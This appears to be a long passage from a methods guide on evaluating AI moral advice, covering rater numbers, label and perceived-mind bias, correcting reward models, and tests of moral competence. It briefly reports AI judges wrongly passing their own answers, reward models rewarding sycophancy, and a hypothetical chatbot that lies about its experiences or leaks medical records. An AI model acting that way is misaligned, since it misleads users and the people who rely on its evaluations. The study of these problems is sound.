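| Effect (*d*) | Points on the scale | Raters in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.23 | about 700 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | about 393 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | about 64 |

Halving the effect size that a study aims to detect quadruples the number of raters it needs. Ibrahim and colleagues planned for *d* = 0.15 and recruited 700 people for each version of the banner. Manoli and colleagues calculated that they needed 787 people to detect a small effect, or about 393 in each of the two groups compared. They recruited 866 for the study with Ezal, but exclusions left 684 and reduced the power to 75%. An evaluator who expects to lose a fifth of the raters should recruit about 490 (393/0.8) for each group.

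Label effects can be small. The effect in the relationship-advice study was about 0.16 standard deviations, and detecting it would take more than 600 raters per group if each rated one text.

Having each person rate several texts reduces this number, but only up to a point. In that study, about 29% of the variation in quality ratings came from stable differences between raters, such as leniency. If each rater scores *k* texts under one label, multiplying the original number of raters by about 0.29 + 0.71/*k* gives the new number needed. For a small effect, five texts each would reduce the number from 393 to about 170 per group, and 20 texts each would reduce it to about 130. Even with unlimited texts, each group would still need about 110 raters.

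The number of texts also limits how precisely a study can compare the quality of AI and human texts. About 19% of the variation in ratings came from differences between individual texts. With ten texts from each source, this alone gives the comparison a standard error of √(2 × 0.19/10), or about 0.2 standard deviations, however many people rate them. With 50 texts from each source, it falls to about 0.09.

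A two-by-two design uses raters efficiently because each person's rating helps estimate both the text effect and the label effect. If each person gives one rating and the standard deviation is 1.5, about 36 people in each of the four cells would be enough to detect the label effect of −0.7 in the invented example.

Finding out whether the label matters more for one kind of text is much harder. In the same example, the AI label lowers ratings of the AI text by 0.6 points and of the human text by 0.8. Detecting that 0.2-point difference would take almost 1,800 people per cell, or about 7,000 in total, so a smaller study that finds no difference is weak evidence that the label affects both texts equally.

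### Recognise when the design has failed

Raters can infer a text's source from its style even when there is no label. This has happened if raters in the blind arm guess the source correctly more often than chance, as most participants in the GPT-4 experiment by Aharoni and colleagues did once they knew that a chatbot had written some of the answers. Garcia and colleagues made GPT-3.5 answers look more human, but readers still guessed the source correctly more often than chance, though less than 60% of the time. One remaining clue was that humans wrote in the first person more often. In the original AI answers, another clue was the word "appropriate", which appeared because the models tended to repeat the wording of the question.

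If style reveals whether a person or an AI wrote a text, an evaluator can drop the texts whose source nearly everyone identifies, or have the same model rewrite both the human and the AI answers. Both methods make the texts less typical of their sources. Comparing ratings of the same text under different labels is safer because the style stays the same, but style can still affect the result if it makes a label hard to believe.

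Raters who disbelieve the labels make the label effect look smaller than it is. The evaluator can identify them because they remember the label correctly but name a different author when asked who really wrote the text. If 30% of raters ignore a label because they disbelieve it, a true effect of −0.7 will look like −0.49. Disbelief is probably most common in the swapped-label arm, so the evaluator should compare its rate across arms. Removing these raters afterwards would create the same problem as removing people who forget the label. It is better to test the labels in a pilot study and replace any text that makes them implausible.

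Swapped labels deceive people, so researchers have to tell participants the truth afterwards, as Nahar and colleagues did. Debriefing matters even more for moral advice, since someone might act on a chatbot's suggestion because they think an ethicist made it. One sign of an inadequate debriefing is that participants still name the false author when asked again. People who have finished may also warn others about the trick, which could explain any fall in belief in the labels as the study goes on. Running all the arms at the same time at least keeps the warnings from affecting only one of them.

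Sometimes blinding is impossible because the AI's identity is part of what raters have to judge. If the chatbot tells the man that it lost a friend to a drunk driver, it is lying, whereas a person who wrote the same sentence could be sharing a true and relevant experience. A rater who gives the sentence a lower score under the AI label therefore isn't necessarily biased. Removing the sentence would make blinding possible, but the evaluator would then be testing different behaviour. When raters justify their scores by pointing out that an AI couldn't have done or felt what the text describes, that is a sign of this problem.

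An evaluator can label every version as AI and vary only what the chatbot claims about its feelings. One group could read the advice alone, another the advice with "this makes me sad", and a third the advice with "I'm an AI and don't have feelings". Raters would then score how sound the advice is and, separately, how honest the chatbot is. The claim may reasonably change the honesty score, but if the soundness score changes while the recommendation and reasons stay the same, that is evidence of perceived-mind bias.

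## Analysing and correcting the ratings

Comparing the average ratings for each combination of text and label gives a rough estimate of the label effect. The averages alone don't show how far off this estimate might be, which depends on how much raters differ in leniency and how much the texts differ in quality. A multilevel model is a regression that also estimates these differences, so it can give a realistic margin of error.

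### A model of the ratings

Suppose raters score several pieces of moral advice, some written by an AI and some by people, and each rater sees either an AI label or a human label on everything. The model for rater *j*'s score of text *i* is

$$R_{ij} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1X_i + \gamma_2S_j + \gamma_3X_iS_j + u_j + v_i + w_iS_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

*X* is +½ if an AI wrote the text and −½ if a person did. *S* is +½ if the text is labelled as AI-written and −½ if it is labelled as human-written. The values below come from the invented two-by-two example, where the AI text averaged 4.6 under the AI label and 5.2 under the human label, and the human text averaged 4.1 and 4.9 respectively.

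| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *γ*₀ | Average of the four cells | 4.7 |
| *γ*₁ | Content effect: how much higher the AI text scores, averaged over labels | +0.4 |
| *γ*₂ | Label effect: how much the AI label changes scores, averaged over texts | −0.7 |
| *γ*₃ | Interaction: label effect on AI text minus label effect on human text | −0.6 − (−0.8) = +0.2 |
| *u* | How lenient this rater is | Varies by rater |
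| *v* | How much better or worse this text is than others from its source | Varies by text |
| *w* | How much more or less the label changes this text's score than average | Varies by text |
| *ε* | Everything else | Random |

If the analyst codes human as 0 and AI as 1, the label coefficient will be −0.8. This is the label's effect on human text only, but it is easy to mistake for the average effect.

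*X* can also record whether the advice is sound, in which case the interaction may be the most important result. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, comments containing a fallacy scored 0.82 points lower under the AI label than under the human label, while sound comments scored about the same under both. The average label effect of −0.41 is therefore too small for the fallacious comments and too large for the sound ones.

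#### Why the texts are a sample

An evaluator usually wants to know about an AI's advice in general, not just the ten pieces in the study. A different ten would have been somewhat better or worse, and *v* accounts for that variation.

Suppose 1,000 people each rate one of 20 texts, ten written by an AI and ten by people, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. If the analyst ignores differences between texts, the content effect of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.095 and looks convincing, at about four standard errors from zero. But if texts account for 19% of the variance, as in the relationship-advice study, the standard error is about 0.3. The effect is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and the AI's advice may be no better than people's.

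The label effect is less vulnerable because every text appears under both labels, so differences in quality cancel. The model must still include *w* because the label can affect some texts more than others, and that variation does not cancel. If the label effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across texts, the standard error rises from 0.095 to about 0.15. The effect of −0.7 would still be clear, but an effect of −0.2 would not.

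If each person rates several texts, *u* keeps the model from treating five scores from one lenient rater as five independent opinions. When raters see both AI and human texts, the analyst should also let the content effect vary by rater, since some people like an AI's style more than others do.

#### Uneven steps on the scale

The model treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, which may be wrong. A many-facet Rasch model instead estimates how hard it is to get from each answer to the next:

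$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here *θ* is how much of the quality the text has, *δ* is how demanding the question is, *α* is how severe the rater is, and *τ* is the additional threshold for answer *k*. If the thresholds are out of order, a higher answer doesn't reliably indicate more of the quality.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fitted such models to hate speech ratings by nine language models. The hurdles were badly out of order for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Yet the language models agreed well about violence, scoring 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, so high agreement doesn't establish that a rating scale works. Human raters had also failed to use the five answers to the genocide question properly, and the question's designers had reduced them to two.

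### Why not just control for perceived mind?

Adding perceived mind to the regression as a control is a problematic way to correct for any distortion it causes in the ratings. Raters usually report how much mind they see in the system after they have seen what it did, and its behaviour can change how much they see.

In four experiments in *The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013), people attributed more mind to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state after reading that someone had intentionally harmed the victim. In the robot's case, a scientist stabbed a robot named George with a scalpel, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*. In a fifth experiment, people attributed less mind to a fully conscious woman whose boss abused her.

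The effect on robots may be smaller than these experiments suggest. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) repeated the George experiment with 429 people and then with 677. Harm raised ratings of George's capacity for pain only slightly. In the larger experiment, the average rose from 2.14 to 2.73 on a seven-point scale when George could show emotions, and from 1.34 to 1.57 when he couldn't. Harm had no clear overall effect on a broader measure of mind.

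In an ethics evaluation, however, the AI is usually the one acting. Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, found that people attribute less mind to a robot that harms someone. In one experiment, 125 people read about a caregiver robot that either attacked an old man as he tripped or failed to support him, and they attributed less agency and consciousness to the robot that attacked. In another, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked an old man or ran to help him. They rated the attacker lower than the helper on agency, experience and consciousness, and the difference was about as large for humans as for robots. An experiment with still pictures found a clear difference only in experience.

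Some of the lost agency may simply be moral disapproval, since this agency scale also included understanding right from wrong.

Whatever the reason, controlling for perceived mind can hide a real difference in ethical quality. Suppose chatbot A gives bad advice that deserves a 4 and chatbot B gives decent advice that deserves a 5. Perceived mind has no effect on the ratings, so they are accurate. But A's bad advice lowers its perceived agency by one point, and generous raters tend to score both agency and advice higher. Among people who read the same advice, each extra point of agency therefore goes with 0.3 extra points for the advice. The regression then reports

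adjusted gap = −1.0 − (0.3 × −1) = −0.7

The control has removed nearly a third of a real difference, and the analyst may think it removed bias.

Good behaviour can have a similar effect, so the problem isn't limited to tests with many bad answers. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2017) links perceived mind to both kindness and harm towards a robot.

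It is safer to measure perceived mind before raters see the AI's behaviour. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, participants looked at a picture of a robot or human and rated how moral it seemed before they judged its decisions. An evaluator could ask raters how much mind they see in chatbots generally, preferably some days before the study so that the question doesn't alert them to the issue. Because the advice can't have influenced those answers, the evaluator can use them to test whether the label matters more to people who already see little mind in chatbots, but not to correct for mind that raters perceive because of the text itself.

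### What a mediation analysis assumes

Researchers often want to know how much of a cue's effect runs through perceived mind. A mediation analysis tries to divide the total effect into an indirect part, which goes through perceived mind, and a direct part, which doesn't. To see what it assumes, it helps to write out the possible causes as arrows:

- Mind cue → perceived mind → rating. This is perceived-mind bias, if the question is only about the advice.
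- Mind cue → rating. A sentence about feelings may annoy a reader in a hurry.
- Rater's generosity → perceived mind, and rater's generosity → rating. Some people give high scores to everything.
- Rating → perceived mind. A rater who likes the advice may decide that its author must understand people.

Randomly assigning the cue means generous raters are no more likely to see it, but it doesn't randomise perceived mind. Generous raters can still score both the AI's mind and its ethics higher. A mediation analysis therefore assumes that the analyst has measured everything that affects both perceived mind and ethics ratings, and that the ratings don't affect perceived mind. Asking about mind first doesn't guarantee that the second assumption holds, because raters may already have judged the advice while reading it.

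The George experiments show how much depends on these assumptions. In the larger one, harm raised pain ratings by about 0.4 points, averaged over both versions of George. Each extra point of pain went with an overall mind rating about half a point higher, so the indirect effect was 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. The total effect was −0.01, so the direct effect had to be −0.21. Wieringa and colleagues infer that people both humanise and dehumanise a harmed robot, perhaps because denying it a mind makes the harm seem more acceptable.

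But anyone who says that a robot feels pain will probably also say that it feels fear, which was part of the broader measure. If only half the link between pain and mind is causal, the indirect effect is 0.10 and the direct effect is −0.11. If none of it is causal, the direct effect is −0.01 and there is no dehumanisation to explain. The total effect is the same in every case because it is the difference between randomly assigned groups.

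For this reason, I would treat the total effect of a randomised cue as the main result and mediation as a suggestion about why it happened. The evaluator can also estimate how much ratings change for each point of perceived mind by dividing one randomised effect by another. If a sentence about feelings raises perceived experience by 0.8 points and the rating by 0.16, then

$$\beta = \frac{0.16}{0.8} = 0.2$$

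This method works only if the sentence affects the rating through perceived experience alone. It would fail if the sentence also bored people or made the chatbot seem more intelligent. Trying several cues is a useful check. If they all give a ratio near 0.2, a shared cause is more plausible than if one gives 0.2 and another −0.5.

### Does "trustworthy" mean the same for a chatbot?

Suppose a human adviser averages 5.5 for trustworthiness and a chatbot 5.0. The gap is hard to interpret if raters judged the person's honesty but the chatbot's reliability. A scale has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way for the person and the chatbot.

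Trust scales are especially prone to this problem because they mix mechanical and personal qualities. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) includes "predictable", which could describe a thermostat, alongside "someone you can count on", which is how people describe a friend. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) describe a related difficulty in robot research, where one scale has to suit robots with very different capabilities while also covering social qualities such as benevolence.

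The usual test fits a series of statistical models to the ratings of the person and the chatbot. Each model requires something more to be equal:

| Step | What must be equal | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong together | Using the same scale for both |
| Metric | How strongly each item follows the underlying quality | Comparing correlations |
| Scalar | The score an item gets at the same level of the quality | Comparing averages |
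| Strict | The random error in each item | Comparing how precisely the items measure |

Analysts commonly check how much each requirement lowers the comparative fit index (CFI), on which 1 is the best score. *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* accepts a requirement if it lowers the CFI by less than 0.01.

That rule can miss serious problems. In *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale*, the index fell by only 0.009 when the researchers required items to work equally well for people who knew little about AI and people who knew more. Yet in the group with less knowledge, some items had negative loadings, meaning answers to them tended to fall as the underlying quality rose. Analysts should therefore check individual items even when the scale passes.

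Such tests usually compare groups such as men and women, but here they compare people who rated a human with people who rated a chatbot. If the evaluator assigned raters to these groups at random, a difference in how an item works probably comes from what they rated rather than from differences between the raters themselves.

Scalar invariance matters most for comparing averages. Suppose people trust a chatbot and a person equally, but score the chatbot 0.8 points lower on "sincere" because the word seems wrong for software. The chatbot's average on a four-item scale would then be 0.2 points lower. The analyst can compare the two using the other three items and report "sincere" separately. Statistics alone can't show whether raters understood the word differently for the chatbot or understood it the same way but judged the chatbot unfairly, so it helps to ask some of them what they meant.

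#### Anchoring vignettes

Raters can also mean different things by a number. Anchoring vignettes are short, fixed cases that everyone scores, so that the analyst can see how each rater uses the scale. In this invented example, both raters score a poor reply, a good reply and the reply under evaluation:

| | Poor reply | Good reply | Reply under evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 2 | 5 | 4 |
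| Second rater | 4 | 7 | 6 |

Both raters put the reply two thirds of the way from the poor anchor to the good one, although their raw scores were 4 and 6. Correcting the scores this way assumes that the raters see the same difference in quality between the two anchors, and that each rater applies the same standards to the anchors as to the real reply.

The labels on the anchors determine what the correction removes. If a rater's anchors and target are all labelled as AI, the correction cancels anything that lowers every AI score equally, whether that is a different standard for chatbots or perceived-mind bias. This helps an evaluator who wants to compare replies fairly, but it would hide the label effect from someone trying to measure it.

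The anchors can also influence the ratings they are meant to correct. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) found that showing people numerical or written anchors changed their ratings of chatbot replies, and that the effect was stronger when they rated two qualities at once. It is safer to give everyone the same anchors after the main ratings and ask one question per screen.

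### Adjusting for raters who disbelieve the label

If some raters disbelieve a label, the analyst can still estimate its effect on the others. Suppose an AI label changes the average rating by −0.42 compared with a human label. Of the raters who saw the AI label, 70% believed it, and nobody who saw the human label suspected an AI. If the label did nothing to the other 30%, then

−0.42 = (0.7 × effect among believers) + (0.3 × 0)

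and the effect among believers is −0.42/0.7 = −0.60.

Dropping the disbelievers instead would bias the comparison, because the human-label group would still contain people like them.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions:

| What really happened | Effect among believers |
|---|---|
| The label had no effect on disbelievers | −0.42/0.7 = −0.60 |
| Disbelievers half suspected an AI and rated 0.2 lower | (−0.42 + 0.06)/0.7 = −0.51 |
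| 20% of the human-label group also thought an AI wrote the text | −0.42/(0.7 − 0.2) = −0.84 |

In the last case, the AI label changed the beliefs of only half the raters, so the same average shift implies a larger effect on each rater in that half.

The adjustment doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the margin of error grows in proportion to the estimate. An interval from −0.66 to −0.18 for the original effect becomes roughly −0.94 to −0.26, even if we treat the 70% as exact.

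To correct the ratings from this study, the evaluator should add 0.42 to the AI-labelled average. Adding 0.60 would overcorrect, because the disbelievers' ratings need no correction. The 0.60 figure is more useful for predicting how people will rate a chatbot when they all know it is one. However, this prediction assumes that the disbelievers would have reacted as the believers did if the label had convinced them, which may not be true.

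### Removing mind cues from preference data

In the invented preference example, 60% of raters chose response A, although its advice was worse and only 40% would have chosen it without the effect of its mind cue. An evaluator who sees only the 60% can't know this, but can estimate the cue's weight, *b*, separately:

1. Write pairs in which both responses give the same advice for the same reasons and one has an extra unit of mind cues.
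2. Ask the same kind of raters to choose. Suppose 69% choose the response with the cue. Since the advice is equal, *b* is the log-odds of that choice: ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80.
3. Convert the original 60% to log-odds: ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41.
4. Subtract the cue's effect: 0.41 − 0.80 = −0.39.
5. Convert back: logistic(−0.39) = 0.40, or 40%.

The correction reverses the ranking, so it needs to be precise. With 500 choices between the matched responses, *b* has a standard error of about 0.10, and the corrected share would probably lie between 36% and 45%. With 50 choices, the range would be roughly 27% to 55%, so either response could be better. Both ranges treat the original 60% as exact, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger.

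*b* also has to be the same in the matched pairs as in the original data. Raters might strongly prefer replies with a sentence of sympathy when the topic is grief, but prefer replies without one when the topic is tax. An evaluator who plans to correct ratings on both topics should estimate *b* separately for each.

### Adjusting, reweighting or retraining

Subtracting *b* adjusts the scores and leaves the raters' choices unchanged, so the correction is easy to check or undo. A developer can correct a reward model in a similar way by subtracting *b* times the number of mind cues in each response from that response's reward, but needs a reliable way to count the cues.

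Another approach is to give less weight to raters who respond strongly to mind cues. Suppose half the raters have *b* = 0.8 and half have *b* = 0.2. Together they choose A about 52% of the time. Keeping only the second group reduces this to 45%, which is closer to the unbiased 40%. Reweighting does not help if every rater has *b* = 0.8.

Reweighting also needs a lot of data from each person. With 20 matched pairs per rater, each estimate of *b* has a standard error of nearly 0.5, so the estimates can't reliably separate the two groups. People who respond less to mind cues may also hold different moral views, in which case reweighting would change whose values the data represent.

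#### Counterfactual pairs

A developer can instead add new training pairs that teach the reward model to ignore the unwanted feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for all five features in their study. They started with pairs in which neither response had the feature, had an AI model rewrite the rejected response to display the feature strongly, and paired the rewrite with the original preferred response, which was still labelled as preferred. They also mixed in ordinary examples so that the training data wouldn't become too unusual.

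The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' disagreement with people's choices fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose for sycophancy and for list formatting, where it went from 12.6% to 17.3%. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

These results are encouraging, but Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test mind cues, and their measure of success wouldn't be suitable for such cues. They counted a reward model as improved when it agreed more with people's choices. If those choices contain perceived-mind bias, a reward model could agree with them more by becoming more biased.

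In their training pairs, the response with the feature also always loses, so the reward model learns to penalise the feature. For mind cues, I would give both responses the same advice, add the cue to one, and record the pair as a tie. Training on these ties pushes the two rewards together, whichever direction the original bias had. The developer can then test the model on new matched pairs, where the rewards should be nearly equal, and on pairs with a real moral difference, where the better advice should still get the higher reward.

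In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four measured features along with the text: length, toxicity, whether the response refused the request, and how closely it matched the prompt. The models' scores for predicting people's choices rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could also add a count of mind cues, then hold it constant when scoring new responses. However, the model would still receive the cues through the text. Oprea and Bâra also found that single features had weak effects and that combinations mattered more, so holding one constant might remove little of the bias.

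| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the scores | A good estimate of the bias from matched texts | The bias may differ between topics or between good and bad answers |
| Reweight the raters | Many matched pairs per rater | Can't remove a bias that everyone shares |
| Add counterfactual pairs | Careful rewrites and a way to retrain the model | Can teach the opposite bias |

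For an evaluation, adjusting the scores is usually enough. Counterfactual pairs make more sense for a reward model, because it will score many responses that no rater has seen.

### When not to correct

Correcting for a bias can add more error than it removes. If a label lowers ratings by 0.1 and the estimate of that effect has a standard error of 0.2, correcting replaces an error of 0.1 with a typical error of 0.2. The evaluator would do better to leave the ratings alone and report that the label might have a small effect.

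A single correction is also wrong when the label affects good and bad answers differently. In the data from Nahar and colleagues, adding 0.41 points to the rating of every AI-labelled comment would close only half the gap for the fallacious comments and would inflate the ratings of the sound ones, which the label hadn't lowered. The evaluator would need a separate correction for each kind, but often collects ratings precisely to find out which comments are sound. Collecting new blind ratings may be easier.

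Some differences in ratings, such as a lower blame score for a chatbot that seems to have meant no harm, aren't errors and need no correction. Borrowing a correction from another study is risky because the bias varies so much between studies.

Even a well-estimated correction applies only to averages, not to individual ratings. Adding 0.42 to every score would turn a 7 into 7.42, which is above the scale's maximum, and would change the scores of raters who ignored the label. Evaluators should publish the original averages next to the corrected ones. If the correction changes which system scores higher, they should compare the two systems again with new raters before choosing between them.

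## Checking ratings against other evidence

Even ratings without perceived-mind bias only record what people think of particular answers. Evaluators need other evidence to find out whether the chatbot would still give good advice if the facts were different.

### Testing for moral competence

When a person gives good moral advice, we usually assume they understand the problem. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that we can't assume this about language models, because good answers don't show that a model has the understanding that would normally produce them. Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties in testing for this understanding in their *Nature* roadmap.

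The "facsimile problem" is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data instead of working through the case, and the answer can look the same either way. The moral tests that experts wrote for humans are online, often with commentary on the answers, so a model may have learned them.

"Moral multidimensionality" means that the right answer depends on many considerations, and that a small change in context can alter it. The last difficulty is pluralism, meaning that moral norms differ between cultures and professions. Freire and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives rather than one stable one. A study that collects one answer per question may therefore record a view the model doesn't express in the next conversation.

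UAB Reporter and the news article *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describe the tests that the roadmap recommends. The drunk driver examples in this table are invented:

| What the evaluator does | Example | Sign of imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an unfamiliar case that resembles a familiar one | A father donates sperm so that his son can have a child | The model condemns it as incest |
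| Changes a relevant fact | The friend slept in his parked car instead of driving | The advice stays the same |
| Changes an irrelevant fact or the format | It happened on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | The advice changes |
| Changes the ethical framework | Biomedical ethics, then military rules of engagement | The reasoning doesn't adapt |

In the sperm donation case, the son would be both the child's father and its half-brother. That resembles incest, although no relatives have had sex. If a model's only objection is incest, it has probably matched the case to a more familiar one. But an objection could also rest on a better reason, such as how the child might feel about its family, so evaluators have to read the reasons as well as the verdict. The example has also appeared in *Nature* and in the news, so newer models may have learned the expected answer. Evaluators will need to keep writing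 new cases and keep them private.

Relevant and irrelevant changes need separate scores. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 of each. A model that never changes its advice gets all the irrelevant changes right and all the relevant ones wrong, while a model that always changes its advice does the reverse. Both would get the same combined score, 20 out of 40.

In these tests, people still have to decide which changes matter, but they can do so by comparing the two versions of the case before any AI has answered. There is no answer yet to make them imagine a mind behind it, so perceived mind can't bias their decision.

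Asking a question in more than one format can reveal problems that a rating of one answer would miss. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

Passing all these tests would be good evidence of competence in Haas and colleagues' sense. Some philosophers require more. Freire and colleagues point out that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it, however well they answer. Joshua May, who co-wrote the roadmap, doesn't think current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be. He told UAB Reporter that talk of AI's moral expertise "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for".

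*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring moral competence by checking whether models meet structural conditions, instead of comparing them with humans. This would avoid raters' biases, but meeting such conditions can't be sufficient for competence, because a person can have perfectly consistent but terrible moral views.

### What published evaluations measure

Few evaluations include tests like these. Snoswell and colleagues counted what the 69 papers in their survey had done:

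| What the evaluation did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Scored the model's verdicts | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 |
| Checked consistency across similar or repeated questions | 28 |
| Scored the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Asked whether verdicts fell within a reasonable range | 10 |
| Tested whether the model noticed missing information | 3 |
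| Let the model act in a changing situation | 2 |

Nearly all the papers that scored the quality of reasoning relied on human judges, so perceived-mind bias could have affected those scores. None checked whether a model's stated reasons had led to its verdict. An evaluator can test this by changing the fact the model gives as its reason. If a chatbot advises reporting a friend's driving because he could kill someone, the evaluator can change the story so that the friend drove only across his own empty field. If the advice stays the same, the stated reason probably didn't determine it.

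Snoswell and colleagues also question the use of reference answers, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. They would rather ask whether a model gives reasonable verdicts, can justify them, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. Consistency is the easiest of these to check without human raters, because the evaluator can compare the model's answers to similar cases.

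Very few of the papers tested a model's actions rather than its answers. Snoswell and colleagues warn that a model's understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them. A chatbot that gives excellent advice about privacy might still leak someone's medical records when it manages their email.

The survey covers papers up to mid-2025, and the number of papers was doubling about every 14 months, so the proportions may have changed since then.

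### Finding what matters in a messy story

Most test cases contain only the facts that matter, so the person who wrote the case has already done part of the moral reasoning. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models could do that part themselves. They gave six language models and a group of laypeople the same five tasks for each case:

1. List up to five morally relevant features.
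2. Divide 100 points among them by importance.
3. Explain why each one matters.
4. Recommend what to do.
5. Say what other information might be relevant.

In each of two experiments, nearly 600 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each task. The first experiment used 12 published cases, such as whether a reviewer should publicly criticise a harmful product. The second used 12 new cases with irrelevant details and less morally loaded language. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. It has rained, a train passes, and three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. His boss tells him not to share what he saw with anyone else. Answering well requires recognising that the children may be neglected and that the train doesn't matter.

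This table converts the results for the first task into the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's list of features to a layperson's:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

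No model did significantly worse than laypeople on any task in the published cases. In the new cases, three models did worse than laypeople at finding the relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighing them. The models still explained their reasons and reached conclusions about as well as laypeople. Four models were better than laypeople at noticing missing information in the published cases, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash kept a notable advantage in the new ones.

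Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary test cases exaggerate models' moral abilities. That is plausible, but the published cases may also have been in the models' training data, and the experiments can't separate the effect of that from the effect of irrelevant details. GPT-4o, which rewrote the new cases, was also one of the models that didn't fall behind. That may be a coincidence, but it would be safer to use a model that isn't in the test. All six models are now well out of date.

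The human answers had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best one for each case but used each model's first answer. In the second experiment they also included answers from professional philosophers, which did no better than those from laypeople. Perhaps philosophers aren't better at such cases, or perhaps the assessors, who were members of the public, didn't recognise better reasoning.

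Although the tasks were specific, the assessors still relied on their impressions. They chose the answer that "best identified" the relevant features without a list of them, and Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced them. On average, 72–73% of assessors agreed with the majority, but with about ten assessors per comparison, choosing at random would put about 62% in the majority.

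### Replacing impressions with a rubric

An evaluator can leave less to impression by using a rubric, a list of specific features that raters look for. For the drunk driver advice, it might include:

- Does the reply mention that the friend could hurt other people?
- Does it suggest talking to him while he is sober?
- Does it say when to call the police?

A rater can answer each question by pointing to a sentence, so perceived mind should affect these answers less than it affects answers about the adviser's character.

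How well a rubric protects against this bias depends on how specific its criteria are. Suppose a rubric has ten yes-or-no criteria, and seeing more mind in a chatbot makes raters 20 percentage points more likely to say yes to vague criteria, such as "shows concern for the friend", but doesn't affect their answers to specific ones. If two criteria are vague, the average total rises by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 criteria, or 4 points out of 100. If all ten are vague, it rises by 20 points, and the rubric offers little protection.

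No published experiment seems to test whether rubrics reduce perceived-mind bias or the effect of an AI label. The nearest evidence from human raters is about race. In an experiment by Quinn, teachers graded the same second-grade story, which mentioned a brother called either Dashawn or Connor. ASCD's *can rubrics reduce grading bias* reports that teachers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to rate the Dashawn version at grade level when they used a vague scale, but that the difference nearly disappeared when they used a rubric. Quinn's own account, *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* in Education Next, notes that the evidence for current anti-bias training is not especially promising. Changing the questions may therefore work better than telling raters to be fair.

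The evidence from AI judges is less encouraging. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains no commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some AI judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. The bias was clear for most judges on coding tests but for only two of the twelve on instruction-following tests. Judges showed less of this bias when using rubrics than when choosing between two answers, but about as much as when giving a single overall score.

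Self-preference is different from perceived-mind bias, so people might not make the same mistake. But on medical questions, the judges favoured themselves more on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy, which fits the idea that vaguer criteria leave more room for bias.

#### What a rubric misses

*MoReBench* has 10 to 30 criteria for each moral dilemma, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each one. In the original test, even leading models missed a substantial share of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this was partly because the rubrics were flawed. The instructions for writing them required criteria that most good answers would meet, but GPT-5.4 judged 44% of the criteria too specific. After AI models rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers.

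Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality better than previously believed. But making any test easier raises scores. With the new criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the rubric barely distinguishes them. Nobody had people write answers to the same dilemmas, so we don't know whether 71% or 89% is better than a typical person would score.

An answer can also earn rubric points for mentioning a consideration without using it well. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write their own rubrics, those by four small models covered 81–86% of what the human rubrics contained, but the same models' answers to the dilemmas scored only 53–58%. Zhu and Lazar accept that the rubrics don't properly test whether an answer's recommendation follows from the considerations it lists.

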